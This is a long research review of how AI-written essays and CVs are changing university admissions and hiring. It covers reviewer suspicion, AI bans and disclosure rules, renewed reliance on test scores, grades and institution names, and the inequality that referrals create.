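Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether suspicion depends on who the writer appears to be. In three online experiments, 940 Americans each read four press releases presented as work samples from freelance writers. Names and photographs indicated the writer's sex, race or nationality. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half to sound like AI, mainly by adding wordy descriptions and swapping common words for rare ones, such as changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". They also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI.

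| Writers compared | Share suspected of using AI |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% |
| White men and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% |
| Men with East Asian names and white American men | 42.0% and 35.1% |

The difference by race could easily be due to chance. Reviewers suspected men more than women only when the text sounded like AI. The difference by nationality is tentative because it was significant on its own but not in a fuller analysis that accounted for writing style.

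Participants' stated likelihood of hiring a writer fell from about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the sample to about 40 when they were sure AI had. The fall was much the same for every group. A group would therefore be treated worse only if participants suspected it more often, and the differences in suspicion were modest. If suspicion lowered a writer's score by the full 35 points, a group that participants suspected seven percentage points more often would score only about 2.5 points lower on average.

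These were crowd workers making hypothetical hiring decisions, and as with the admissions officers, some may have disliked the writing before they suspected AI. Their reasons for suspicion were also inconsistent. Some took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, while others took them as a sign of a human writer.

The edits suggest that readers and simple detectors make nearly opposite mistakes. A detector that measures predictability tends to flag plain, common words, but these readers were suspicious of long and unusual ones. A non-native writer with a small vocabulary may therefore be safer with a human reader than with such a detector, while one who relies on a thesaurus may be worse off with the human reader.

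Evidence from schools is less reassuring about race. Chambers and Kelley cite a survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers reported this as white or Latino teenagers. These are self-reports, and the figures don't separate accusations based on a teacher's own judgment from those based on an AI detector. Still, the survey doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment. Kadoma and colleagues chose Black names associated with well-off families, so they would have missed any suspicion that depends on a reader assuming that the writer is poor. Teachers also know their pupils and may accuse those whose work is better than they expected, a mistake that admissions readers can also make when they have an applicant's transcript.

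Chambers and Kelley also describe autistic people who were accused of using AI for writing they did themselves, including a professor accused over emails. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how often readers suspect autistic writers of using AI.

### Recruiters who think they rejected real people

Employers seem to know that they make such mistakes. In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 89% of 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because the applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). The wider survey seems to have covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026, *Is That Applicant Real?*).

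The survey comes from a vendor, Greenhouse, which promotes AI interviews as the remedy. The 89% is a share of employers, not candidates, so a recruiter who remembers one doubtful rejection in a year counts as much as one who rejects hundreds. Respondents also can't know whom they wrongly rejected, because they never met them. The question combines fake applicants with AI-written CVs, although someone with an AI-written CV may be a genuine applicant. The survey is good evidence that recruiters reject people on suspicion, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

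Cawley (2026) reports in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. This rewriting takes time and can make an honest CV worse.

### Leaving applicants to guess

Few universities give applicants formal guidance on AI, according to Isley and colleagues. Without it, reviewers apply their own rules, so two applicants who used AI in the same way can get different marks. Neither can know in advance what would count against them.

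Applicants who have nobody to ask find it harder to guess what selectors will accept. Anderson teaches writing to low-income applicants whose parents didn't go to college, and reports in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026) that these applicants now study AI's prose style to avoid it. Anderson also describes conflicting policies. The Common App, the shared form that many American colleges use, treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their own ideas and others allow proofreading tools. An applicant to five colleges may face five policies, and a pupil at a well-staffed school has a counsellor to sort them out.

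Saying nothing is therefore the hardest option to defend, because the penalty remains and its size depends on who reads the file.

### Whether a widely broken ban hurts honest applicants

At the master's programme, the ban on AI apparently didn't hurt the applicants who obeyed it, on average, even though about half ignored it. AI users wrote better essays but were admitted less often than similar applicants who didn't use AI. When the number of places is fixed, the places AI users lose go to other applicants. With 45% of applicants using AI, as in 2024, a 3.5-point gap in admission rates means that non-users gained about 1.6 points compared with a round in which AI use made no difference.

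However, averages hide the losses of some honest applicants, including those whose own style sounds like AI. If readers suspect a third of human-written essays, and their mistakes are independent, an honest applicant who submits five essays has an 87% chance of having at least one suspected. Most of those suspicions will be mild and do little harm, but a few applicants will face strong suspicion on every essay.

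Applicants can also lose a place to someone whose AI use nobody notices. The two estimates of the penalty differ by 1.1 points per essay, which suggests roughly how much AI raises a score when the reader doesn't object. A skilled user with two or three such essays might gain two or three points. An unenforced ban therefore benefits applicants who use AI without being noticed, while those whose AI use is obvious lose the most.

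Honest non-native writers are especially at risk of being marked down, because readers compare their essays with those of other international applicants, most of whom now use AI. Nobody has estimated how much this lowers their chances of admission. Researchers could do so with Isley and colleagues' data, by comparing admission rates before and after 2023 for international applicants whose essays GPTZero labelled human.

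A gatekeeper that wants a ban should enforce it the same way for everyone, using a detector it has tested and a further check before any rejection. It should tell reviewers to leave the question of AI to that process. If it won't do this, it would do better to drop the ban. It's unclear how much a ban alone deters people from using AI. Isley and colleagues think AI use may be higher in programmes that allow it, but they had no such programme for comparison.

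### Permitting AI

Letting applicants use AI puts honest and dishonest applicants on equal terms and spares non-native writers the extra burden of a ban. Freelancer.com even supplied an AI tool for writing cover letters. Cui and colleagues found that 65% of the workers who had access tried it and that it helped to write 17% of all cover letters. As a result, tailored letters soon counted for much less with employers.

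Allowing applicants to use AI won't stop reviewers from marking down writing they dislike. Participants in Kadoma and colleagues' study had no ban to enforce, but they were still far less willing to hire people they suspected of using AI. A selector that allows AI has to tell its reviewers so and give them a marking scheme based on the text's content. It could also stop asking them, even informally, whether an essay sounds like AI.

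Allowing AI also helps applicants more if they know how to use it. Anderson cites a College Board study of more than 10,000 students, parents and teachers, which found that private schools were more than twice as likely as public schools both to allow generative AI and to have policies on it. Anderson argues that if some colleges permit AI, not using it becomes a disadvantage. Selectors can reduce this inequality by publishing examples of acceptable use, or by offering every applicant the same free tool, which Freelancer.com didn't do.

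Selectors can allow applicants to use AI for wording and still forbid invention. Onrec's *AI-Generated CVs Are Slowing UK Hiring* (2026), an opinion piece in a recruitment trade publication, argues that using AI to improve grammar or structure is very different from using it to make up qualifications. A rule that applicants must answer for the truth of every statement, however they drafted it, is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, because a selector can check a job title or a degree with the employer or university without using an AI detector.

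### Requiring disclosure

Readers seem to punish people for disclosing AI use, which makes it difficult to compromise by letting applicants use AI as long as they say so. Kadoma and colleagues considered AI labels as a remedy for unequal suspicion, but concluded from earlier research that labels might not reduce the negative view of people who use AI. Isley and colleagues cite work by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans on a "disclosure penalty", in which people persistently devalued creative writing when they knew AI had generated it. Creative writing is a harsh test, because readers value its originality. In the Dutch cover-letter experiment, recruiters who knew which letters were AI-assisted didn't mark those letters down, but they favoured applicants who had written without help.

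If reviewers mark down admitted AI use as much as suspected use, applicants who used AI do better by not disclosing it. The officers in Isley and colleagues' test suspected about 71% of AI-written essays, so an applicant who kept quiet would avoid suspicion about 29% of the time. Disclosure helps an applicant only if readers deduct less than about 70% as much for admitted use as for suspected use, or if the gatekeeper can prove concealment and punishes it. Otherwise, a disclosure rule hurts candid applicants more than those who keep quiet.

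A declaration that an applicant didn't use AI is also weak evidence. Every applicant to the master's programme signed a similar declaration, yet by 2025 most were submitting essays that AI had apparently written.

Disclosure can still be useful if the people who score the applications never see it. The gatekeeper could then use it for the earlier test of whether applicants who had help do worse once selected. It would store the answers separately from the applications and ask about help from paid coaches, teachers and relatives as well as chatbots.

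## Giving more weight to test scores, grades and institution names

Selectors who give less weight to essays and more to test scores, grades and university names don't have to work out who used AI. At highly selective American colleges, test scores predict first-year grades well and help some poorer applicants stand out. But using them may barely raise the average grades of an admitted class, even though it changes who gets in. The name of an elite university is a worse substitute for essays than test scores are, because rich applicants are much more likely to attend one than less wealthy applicants with the same scores.

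### What universities changed, and why

Duke University's admissions office used to rate applicants from one to five in six categories, but it stopped rating essays and test scores in the 2023–24 round, The Duke Chronicle (2024) reported. Christoph Guttentag, the dean of admissions, said the office stopped rating essays because of generative AI and admissions consultants. Staff still read the essays to learn about the applicant, but they no longer assume that an essay shows how well the applicant writes. Duke kept rating curriculum, grades, extracurricular activities and recommendations, according to Inside Higher Ed, so the essay's weight didn't move to tests.

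Other universities have cut supplementary essays, which applicants write on top of the main Common App essay. The University of Virginia dropped a question about identity for the 2025–26 round and told The Cavalier Daily (2025) that it wanted to reduce applicants' workload. Politics may also have mattered, since Bloomberg Government's *Top Colleges Remove Identity-Focused Essays After Trump Attacks* (2025) describes leading colleges removing such questions that autumn. Tulane, Georgia and Cornell had also cut supplementary essays by August 2026, when the Washington Post (2026) reported growing strain on students who apply to as many colleges as they can.

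In Times Higher Education's *Some colleges drop supplemental essays for 2026–27* (2026), administrators said the essays hadn't helped much in making decisions. AI could be the reason, but it's also possible that the essays had never helped.

Universities that are bringing back tests usually talk about student preparation. Columbia will require the SAT or ACT, the two main American admissions tests, from the 2027–28 round. Its *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy* (2026) says a faculty review found scores to be a useful indicator of success, and doesn't mention AI. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other seven Ivy League universities had already restored their requirements or planned to. Such requirements are still the exception. WTOP's *How Important Are SAT and ACT Scores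 in College Admissions?* (2025) cites a count of more than 2,000 four-year colleges that don't require scores for autumn 2026, though *More college applicants are opting to include SAT or ACT scores* (Allen, 2026) reports that more applicants are sending them anyway.

The University of California (UC) doesn't consider test scores. Its governing board dropped them in 2020 against the faculty's advice (CalMatters, 2026). In June 2026 the chair of the faculty senate, Ahmet Palazoglu, announced a review and said that preparation for college was a growing problem, according to KPBS's *University of California faculty to review SAT/ACT policy, preparatory course requirements* (2026). Palazoglu's *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu on BOARS undergraduate admissions review* (2026) gives the review until 12 February 2027 to report on tests, and the board should receive recommendations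 by June. UC applicants for autumn 2027 don't need scores.

The UK kept its personal statement but split it into three questions from 2026 entry: why applicants want to study the subject, how their studies have prepared them, and what else they have done to prepare. The total limit is still 4,000 characters. UCAS, the UK's shared admissions service, explains in *Reforming admissions* that 83% of applicants it surveyed found the old statement stressful, and that they relied heavily on other people's help. It doesn't mention AI there, and Tes' *Ucas changes* criticises the earlier reform report for sidestepping the subject.

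In a survey that UCAS (2025) published, 65% of teachers in England who knew about the new three-question personal statement said it had improved applications. The figure was 73% in schools with the most disadvantaged pupils and 61% in those with the fewest. One teacher said that an adult was now less likely to write the statement for a pupil. But these are opinions from the first autumn of the new format, before universities had made their decisions, and pupils can use an LLM to answer the three questions as easily as they could use it to write a single statement.

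### How closely essays and scores track family income

People who oppose the SAT often say that it measures family wealth. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) examined whether essays are less closely tied to income. They studied about 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016 and who each wrote four essays of up to 350 words. Software sorted the essays' content into 70 topics and measured 89 features of style, such as the use of commas and long words. The researchers then tested how well content and style each predicted income and SAT scores for applicants whose data they hadn't used to build the model.

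| Information used | Variation in household income predicted | Variation in SAT scores predicted |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% | – |
| Essay style | 13% | 44% |
| Essay topics | 16% | 49% |
| Topics and style together | 17% | 53% |

Applicants with higher scores wrote more about human nature and searching for answers, while those with lower scores wrote more about time management and family relationships.

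These results show that a university can't remove family background from an application by dropping the test and keeping the essay. They don't show that essays favoured rich applicants more than tests did. Alvero and colleagues had no data on how readers judged the essays, and a reader who learns that an applicant works evenings to support a family may count that in their favour. The model's 70 topics also provide many more clues to income than a single score does.

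AI has probably weakened the link between style and income since 2016, because anyone can now use it to produce long words and correct commas. The link between content and income may have changed less, since a chatbot doesn't change the experiences an applicant has to write about. Duke says it now values content over style, which makes sense if AI supplies the style, but content tracked income more closely than style did.

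Essays might still deserve some weight if they predict how students will do. *The topography of thought* reports that students whose application essays covered more ground later got higher grades, even in subjects such as engineering that involve little essay writing. A university would have to test whether that holds for essays written with an LLM, which can add breadth on request.

### How well test scores predict grades

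The strongest evidence for tests comes from *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), a study of 14,620 students who started between 2017 and 2023 at several of the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Among students from similar backgrounds, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those who scored 1200. A similarly large gap in high-school grades, between 4.0 and 3.2, predicted a difference of less than 0.1 points in first-year grades.

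Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found much the same in a study of Dartmouth alone, *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*. Gaebler and colleagues studied an American master's programme in public policy, where the test was the GRE and the outcome was grades in first-semester economics and statistics courses.

| Variation in grades explained by | Ivy-Plus colleges | Dartmouth | Master's programme |
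|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Test score alone | 19% | 22% | – |
| Both | 19% | 25% | 31% |

High-school grades predict college grades poorly here partly because nearly everyone at these colleges had excellent ones. Dartmouth students' high-school grades averaged about 3.9 out of 4, which leaves little variation to predict from. Grades also mean different things at different schools. When Friedman and colleagues compared only students from the same high school, the link between school grades and college grades was more than 50% stronger, though test scores were still the better predictor.

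Grades are better predictors in less selective settings. Allensworth and Clark followed pupils from Chicago's public schools and found that high-school grades predicted who would finish college much better than ACT scores did. Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that their study covered a general population of pupils before any college had selected them. Finishing a degree may also depend on turning up and handing work in, which school grades reflect but a one-off test doesn't. An open-access university therefore shouldn't assume that Dartmouth's results apply to it.

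### Whether the scores are biased

If coaching inflated rich applicants' scores, poorer students should do better at college than richer classmates with the same score. Friedman and colleagues found no sign of this. Students from less advantaged high schools got slightly lower grades than others with equal scores, though the 0.03-point difference could be chance. Students whose parents hadn't been to college got grades 0.07 points lower.

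This is reassuring, but it covers only students who enrolled. When Dartmouth required all applicants to submit scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, and 3.8% of other applicants in that range. The advantaged students admitted with those scores may therefore have needed stronger applications in other respects. If those strengths also made them better students, they could hide some bias in the test. Friedman and colleagues adjusted for athletes and alumni's children, among others, but could not adjust for everything that impressed admissions officers.

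Poorer students also have lower scores on average and are less likely to take the test. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to unequal schools and neighbourhoods, so in their view the test measures a real difference in preparation. A university that wants the best-prepared class can accept that difference, but one that wants to know who could do well with better teaching also needs to know about each applicant's school and neighbourhood.

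### Better predictions can produce a similar class

Gaebler and colleagues found that test scores looked much less important for choosing a class than for predicting every applicant's grades. Using 13,092 applications from nine rounds, they simulated admitting the 20% with the highest predicted grades. When the model used undergraduate grades and measures of the applicant's university, the simulated class averaged 3.58 in the two courses. Adding GRE scores almost doubled the share of variation in grades that the model explained, from 18% to 35%, but raised the class average only to 3.63.

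Most applicants were clearly above or below the cutoff either way. Those whose result changed tended to be near it, so some borderline applicants took the places of others.

Gaebler and colleagues then added 396 details from transcripts, CVs, recommendation letters and essays. The gain from GRE scores fell from 0.05 points to 0.03, because the other documents already contained some of the same information. If AI makes the essays and letters uninformative, the gain should rise again, but for this programme it would reach roughly 0.05 at most, the gain when the model had none of those details.

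The averages change little, but many individual applicants gain or lose a place. In the simpler version, the decision changed for 13.4% of applicants. Half of them gained a place and half lost one, so a third of the class was replaced. The applicants who got in because of their scores were expected to do about 0.15 grade points better than those they replaced, which is less than half the gap between a B+ and an A-.

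This evidence comes from one programme, and Gaebler and colleagues had to estimate the grades of everyone who didn't enrol. Few students there get less than a B-, which left little room for one class to do much better than another. A course that many students fail might gain more from using a test.

### Whether optional tests widen access

The main argument that poorer applicants lose when tests are optional rests on Dartmouth's results. Sacerdote and colleagues counted applicants as less advantaged if their parents hadn't been to college, their high school was among the 20% most disadvantaged, or their neighbourhood's income was below the national median. In the 2021 and 2022 rounds, 46% of all applicants withheld their scores, 26,000 in total. The researchers could see about 5,000 of these scores because some students had sent them when they took the test and later asked Dartmouth not to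 use them.

Among less advantaged applicants who scored at least 1420, about 10.2% of those who submitted their score got in, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't. The gap was proportionally as wide among those who scored between 1450 and 1490 (7.4% against 2.0%), so higher scores among submitters don't fully explain it. Advantaged applicants gained much less from submitting.

Applicants didn't know how Dartmouth would read their scores. They could see that the typical student there had scored about 1520, so a 1400 seemed low. But admissions staff judge a score in light of the applicant's circumstances, and 1400 is outstanding at a school where three-quarters of pupils score below 1200.

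Scores also helped most when an applicant's school had sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications over the four rounds. These applicants resemble the newcomers in the earlier example, but a test score means the same whether or not the college has heard of their school.

Some applicants who withheld a score might not have more than tripled their chances by submitting it, though. Those who hid a good score may have been weaker in other ways, and the estimates assume that the 5,000 applicants whose scores were visible were typical of the rest.

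The opposing evidence covers whole groups of students instead of high scorers. *Test-Optional College Admissions* uses data from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021. After tests became optional, underrepresented students didn't apply to elite colleges at higher rates, but those colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, especially those with lower incomes or parents who hadn't been to college. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, reviews the wider research and concludes that test-optional colleges on average enrol more women, racial minorities and lower-income students. Early studies found little change, but the effects appeared over a longer period.

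Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different losses. Sacerdote and colleagues themselves suggest that the places lost by high-scoring disadvantaged applicants went partly to disadvantaged applicants with lower scores. If so, disadvantaged applicants as a group can gain or stay level while the highest scorers among them lose.

Students who enroll without submitting a test score may also earn lower grades, though not necessarily failing ones. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, they did about as well as students who had submitted scores of roughly 1300.

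UC's ban on scores goes further, since applicants can't use even a good score. In August, members of the California State Senate (2026) asked the university to bring tests back as soon as possible, citing a report that new students at UC San Diego had become much less well prepared over five years. The pandemic disrupted schools in the same period, so the decline alone can't show how much dropping the tests contributed.

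### Essays and interviews in Denmark

Numbers do not always beat written and spoken evidence, despite the results of the American studies. Danish universities fill some places strictly by school grades and others by assessing essays, interviews, tests and similar evidence. Gandil and Leuven (2022), in *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device*, used records on every applicant in the country to compare people who narrowly gained a place with people who narrowly missed one under each system. Admission had a better effect on people's chances of completing a degree when it was based on the alternative criteria than when it was based on grades.

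The study is strong evidence that grades leave out something useful, but it doesn't show that essays supply it, because the alternative route combines several criteria. Part of the benefit may also come from who applies, since choosing the route that takes more work suggests interest in the course. The study predates ChatGPT, and an LLM can do most of the work of the essay but not of the interview. A Danish university that now doubts its essays could drop them and keep the interview and the test, instead of going back to grades alone.

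### Employers' grade cut-offs and campus lists

Employers rarely have applicants' test scores. The nearest equivalents are a minimum degree grade and a list of universities where they recruit. Both are quick to use, which matters when hundreds of people apply for each job.

It is much less clear how far AI has led employers to rely more on grades or institution names. A recruiter's account of the firm going back to a few favourite campuses is only an anecdote. A survey in 2025 or 2026 could show that grade cut-offs had become more common, but the cause could be the number of applicants or a weak market for graduates. The better-measured examples of employers turning to credentials come from other settings. Shoag found that employers asked for more education when they lost access to credit reports, and clients on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation as cover letters became less useful.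 It would be surprising if graduate recruiters reacted very differently, but that is a prediction.

Klasik cites research showing that top banks, law firms and management consultancies already put disproportionate weight on Ivy League degrees. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) measured the effect of attending such a college by studying applicants on waiting lists, whose admission depends partly on luck. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average leading state university almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm and raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%.

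Since luck decided which of these applicants got in, those who did can't have been much more able at 18. The college may have taught them more, introduced them to recruiters or changed what jobs they wanted. Some of the effect probably comes from employers' preference for the college's name, and an employer that gives the name more weight would increase the effect.

Children from the richest 1% of families are more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with similar test scores. Most of that gap comes from admissions decisions, which favour alumni's children, athletes and applicants with impressive non-academic records. Chetty and colleagues found that these advantages were either unrelated or negatively related to success after college. An employer that recruits only on those campuses therefore adopts the colleges' preferences as well as their judgment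 of ability. Even if it interviews fairly, rich students are more likely to be among its candidates than middle-class students with similar scores.

A grade cut-off avoids that problem but measures less than it seems to. In the master's programme, undergraduate grades alone explained only 8% of the variation in later grades, and adding information about the applicant's university raised this to 18%. So the university's name carries some information about academic ability, and the same grade can mean different things at different universities. Neither figure measures performance at work. An employer can check whether grades predict that by comparing its recent hires' degree grades with how they have done in the job. If the link is weak, the cut-off only reduces the number of applications. A random draw would do that too, without favouring universities that mark generously.

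### Reading scores against the applicant's school

If a college uses tests, the Dartmouth evidence supports comparing each score with those of other pupils at the applicant's school. Applicants from richer neighbourhoods have much higher scores. They got in at about the same rate as applicants from poorer neighbourhoods, but a simulation that applied the same scoring rule to everybody gave them much better chances. In *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* the economist David Deming argues for comparing scores within schools, because a high score reflects family resources and school quality as well as talent.

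The method works only if the college sees the scores. It could require them, with exemptions for people who can't reach a test centre, or keep them optional and publish the scores of students it admitted from different kinds of schools. Publishing costs almost nothing, but it helps only if the applicants with the least advice find the figures and trust them. A requirement is a more reliable way to get scores from high scorers, but it may put off people who haven't taken the test. UC's review will also consider the state tests that pupils take at 16 or 17. Using those would spare Californians at public schools an extra exam but wouldn't cover applicants from other states.

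Klasik reports that admissions officers who know more about an applicant's school and neighbourhood admit more students from under-resourced backgrounds, but that enrolment hardly changes. Students who can't afford to attend gain little from an offer, so colleges shouldn't expect too much from this context alone.

### Asking for school work and checking achievements

A college that still wants to see how applicants write could ask for a school essay with the teacher's marks and comments. The applicant wrote it for another purpose, and the teacher knows the pupil's other work. But pupils use AI for homework too, so the essay should be one they wrote in class. It should also come from an ordinary assignment that every school sets, because a long research project mainly shows that the school offers one. Readers would have to ignore the mark, since teachers' standards differ. Nobody seems to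 have tested whether such essays predict college grades better than personal statements, but a university could do so with a few hundred of its own students.

Selectors could also give more weight to achievements they can verify. Checking a prize or a role in a charity deals with false claims, but competitions, instruments and unpaid placements still cost money. At Duke, activities and recommendations supplied a third of the rated points before the change and supply half now, if the four remaining categories count equally. Chetty and colleagues' results suggest that this shift is the wrong direction for a college that wants to help poorer applicants or to pick those who will do best later. A college that gives credit for achievements should include paid jobs and looking after relatives, which an employer or a school counsellor can confirm.

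## Relying on referrals and personal contacts

An employer that distrusts written applications can instead hire people known to someone it trusts. Many recruiters say AI is pushing them to do this, but hiring records from 2025 and 2026 don't show that referrals account for more hires than before. A referral gives a candidate a bigger advantage than it used to, because the odds for everyone else have fallen so much. People tend to refer others like themselves, so groups with fewer people in good jobs receive fewer referrals.

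### Whether referrals have grown

Over 70% of hiring managers in a survey described by StaffingHub consider referrals more dependable than résumés. A senior recruiter quoted in a press release, Recruiting News Network's *AI Has Quadrupled Job Applications and Quietly Broken Hiring* (2026), said a flood of AI-generated applications had led their team to focus on contacting pre-vetted candidates. What recruiters do may differ from these stated preferences.

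Records from recruiting software show little shift toward referrals. Employ's *Hiring Benchmarks Report*, which covers 6,640 employers, puts referrals at 7.5% of hires in 2025. Ordinary applicants made up 60.6%, almost the same as a year earlier. Among Ashby's customers, referrals supply 18% of hires, or 15% at start-ups, and Westmark (2026) says in *The State of Startup Hiring* that their share has been falling. One exception is Juniper Square, a company in Ashby's *Talent Trends*, where referrals have risen to more than 20% of hires, though the company has worked hard to get them.

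The best sign of a shift comes from 1.2 million interview reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor. The share of interviews that came from online applications fell from 76% in 2023 to 66% in 2025, according to StaffingHub. But over half of that lost share went to recruiters who approached candidates themselves, whose share grew from 8.6% to 14.8%, HR Dive reports. Referrals produced 7.9% of interviews, compared with 10% in an older Glassdoor study, *Why Interview Sources Matter in Hiring*.

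It isn't clear that AI caused even the move away from online applications. StaffingHub blames polished, AI-written applications that recruiters can't tell apart. Glassdoor's lead researcher, quoted in Doss's *5 ways to find your next role (beyond applying online)* (2026), points out that hiring rates have fallen for two years, which would also make applying online less fruitful. The use of contacts can also change considerably without AI. In Germany, personal contacts accounted for 24.9% of new hires in 2010 (IAB, *Besetzungswege 2010 in Deutschland, West und Ost*, 2011) and just under 30% in 2015 (IAB, 2016).

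The German figures are much higher than the American ones, probably because employers in the German survey reported which route led to the hire, while the recruiting software behind the American figures counts only logged referrals. If a friend recommends someone who then applies online, the software may record an ordinary application. Hiring through informal contacts could therefore have grown without showing up in these records.

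### How much a referral is worth to an applicant

The share of hires that come through referrals is a poor guide to how much a referral helps. Westmark, in *Are referred candidates more likely to get hired?*, analysed 38 million applications from 2021 to 2024. Offers to people who applied directly fell from 7 to 2 per 1,000 applications over that period. The offer rate for referred candidates fell proportionally less, so their relative advantage grew. On average, 40% of referred candidates got an interview and 16% of those interviewed reached the offer stage, or about 64 in every 1,000 referred candidates.

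Much of the advantage of being referred predates ChatGPT. In 2016, employers using one recruiting platform hired one in 16 referred candidates and one in 152 direct applicants, a ratio of 9.5 (Maurer, 2016, *Lever Study Shows 1 in 100 Candidates Is Hired*). On another platform, referred candidates were 11 times as likely as direct applicants to be hired from 2021 to 2025 (Niderost, 2025, *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report*). Referred candidates may be better suited to the job, so these comparisons don't show how much the referral itself helps.

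Recruiters' own outreach has a different bias. It can reach people with no contacts at the company, but only those the recruiters can find. Niderost reports that 46% of the hires made this way in 2025 were people already in the company's database, up from 26% in 2021. A first-time job-seeker is unlikely to be in that database.

### Why employers trust referrals

An employee who has worked with an applicant knows things that a CV doesn't show. If that knowledge makes referrals useful, referrers who understand the job should give better ones, and they seem to. For business roles, *Recruiting Operations Benchmarks* (Westmark, 2026) found that employers hired 5.2% of candidates whose referrer did the same kind of work and 3.1% of those whose referrer didn't. The applicant also learns about the job from the referrer. *How much does "who you know" affect your chances* (World Economic Forum, 2015)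 gives this as a reason referrals more often end in a match.

The employee also risks their reputation by recommending someone hopeless. An LLM doesn't reduce that risk, which is why Kessler trusts a recommendation regardless of who drafted it. But a bonus for each successful referral gives employees a reason to recommend people they hardly know. Career advisers now tell applicants to contact employees at companies they want to join. If employees refer everyone who asks, selectors will eventually learn as little from a referral as from a cover letter.

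Referrals save time as well. In Ashby's data, 52% of referred candidates pass the first screen, compared with 35% of all candidates. But employers decide who passes, and an employer who favours colleagues' friends would produce the same figures. How people perform once hired is a better test.

*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) finds consistent evidence that referred workers are more productive for the time they work, more inventive and slower to leave. It cites more than a dozen studies, including work by Burks and colleagues, by Brown, Setren and Topa, and by Pallais and Sands. Shopify's head of recruiting said at an Ashby event that the company had looked for a difference in performance between referred and other hires and found none. He gave no figures, so it's hard to know how large a difference Shopify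 could have missed.

Both results could be right. An employer that knows a lot about referred candidates and little about the rest will choose better among the referred, even if the two groups are equally able. If it then interviews everyone thoroughly, as Shopify may do, most of that difference should disappear. So referred hires may perform better only because employers know more about them when choosing, not because people with contacts are more able.

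### Two models of how referrals create inequality

Economists have two main accounts of how referrals help some people at others' expense. In Montgomery's 1991 model, as Bolte and colleagues summarise it, able workers tend to know other able workers. Suppose 50% of all applicants are strong, but 70% of strong employees' friends are. An employer with a strong employee should then hire that employee's friend, even if it knows nothing else about the friend.

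Applicants without such a friend then look worse. Suppose employers hire 400 of 1,000 applicants through strong employees. About 280 of the 400 are strong, which leaves 220 strong people among the other 600, or 37%, compared with 50% of all the applicants. Employers therefore offer these 600 people less, including the 220 who are as good as the 280 strong people already hired. Economists call this a lemons effect, after the used-car market, where buyers suspect that any car still for sale has something wrong with it.

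Bolte and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when having contacts is unrelated to ability. Their model has two groups, blues and greens, which could stand for men and women, or for people from richer and poorer families. Each employer has one retiring employee, who refers one person from the next generation. The employer sees exactly how good that person is and either hires them or takes somebody at random from an open pool of people who never had a referral and people whom other employers turned down.

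Suppose 2,000 applicants, half blue and half green, compete for 1,000 jobs. Half of each group is strong. The retiring generation has 700 blues and 300 greens, and each retiree refers a random applicant from their own group.

| | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Referrals received | 700 | 300 |
| Applicants with at least one referral | 503 | 259 |
| Strong applicants hired through a referral | 252 | 130 |
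| Hired from the open pool | 286 | 333 |
| Total hired | 538 | 462 |

Some applicants get several referrals, so 700 referrals reach only 503 blues. Employers hire the strong half of the people referred to them and send the rest to the pool. They then fill the remaining 619 jobs at random from the pool, so everyone in it has a 38% chance of being hired. Greens get more of these jobs because more of them are still looking, but blues still get more jobs overall.

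Blues also earn more, because employers who want the same person bid up the wage. About 78 strong blues have two or more referrals, compared with 18 strong greens.

Referrals help some greens and hurt others. If employers ignored referrals and filled every job at random, they would hire 500 greens, half of them strong. With referrals they hire 462, of whom 271 are strong. Referrals therefore reduce the number of greens hired by 38 but raise the number of strong greens hired by 21. All of that gain goes to the 130 strong greens with a referral. The other 370 strong greens see their chances of being hired fall from 50% to 38%.

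The example also shows why referrals matter more when applications stop being informative. Its employers learn nothing about anyone in the open pool. If they could pick out the strong applicants in the pool, all 1,000 jobs would go to the 1,000 strong people, 500 from each group, and a referral would make no difference to who got hired. But Bolte and colleagues find that even when an employer can see exactly how good its one candidate from the pool is, referred workers keep an advantage because they have already had an extra chance elsewhere. To remove that advantage, employers also need time to look at many candidates.

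### How long the gap lasts

In this example, blues start with 400 more jobs than greens, and their lead falls to 75 in the next generation and 14 in the one after. The lead shrinks more slowly if referrals fill more of the jobs. If nine applicants in ten were good enough to hire on a referral, it would fall to 167 and then 71.

The gap eventually closes only if both groups favour their own members to a similar degree. If blues and greens both tend to refer blues, as may happen when men and women both think of men for a job, blues stay ahead permanently.

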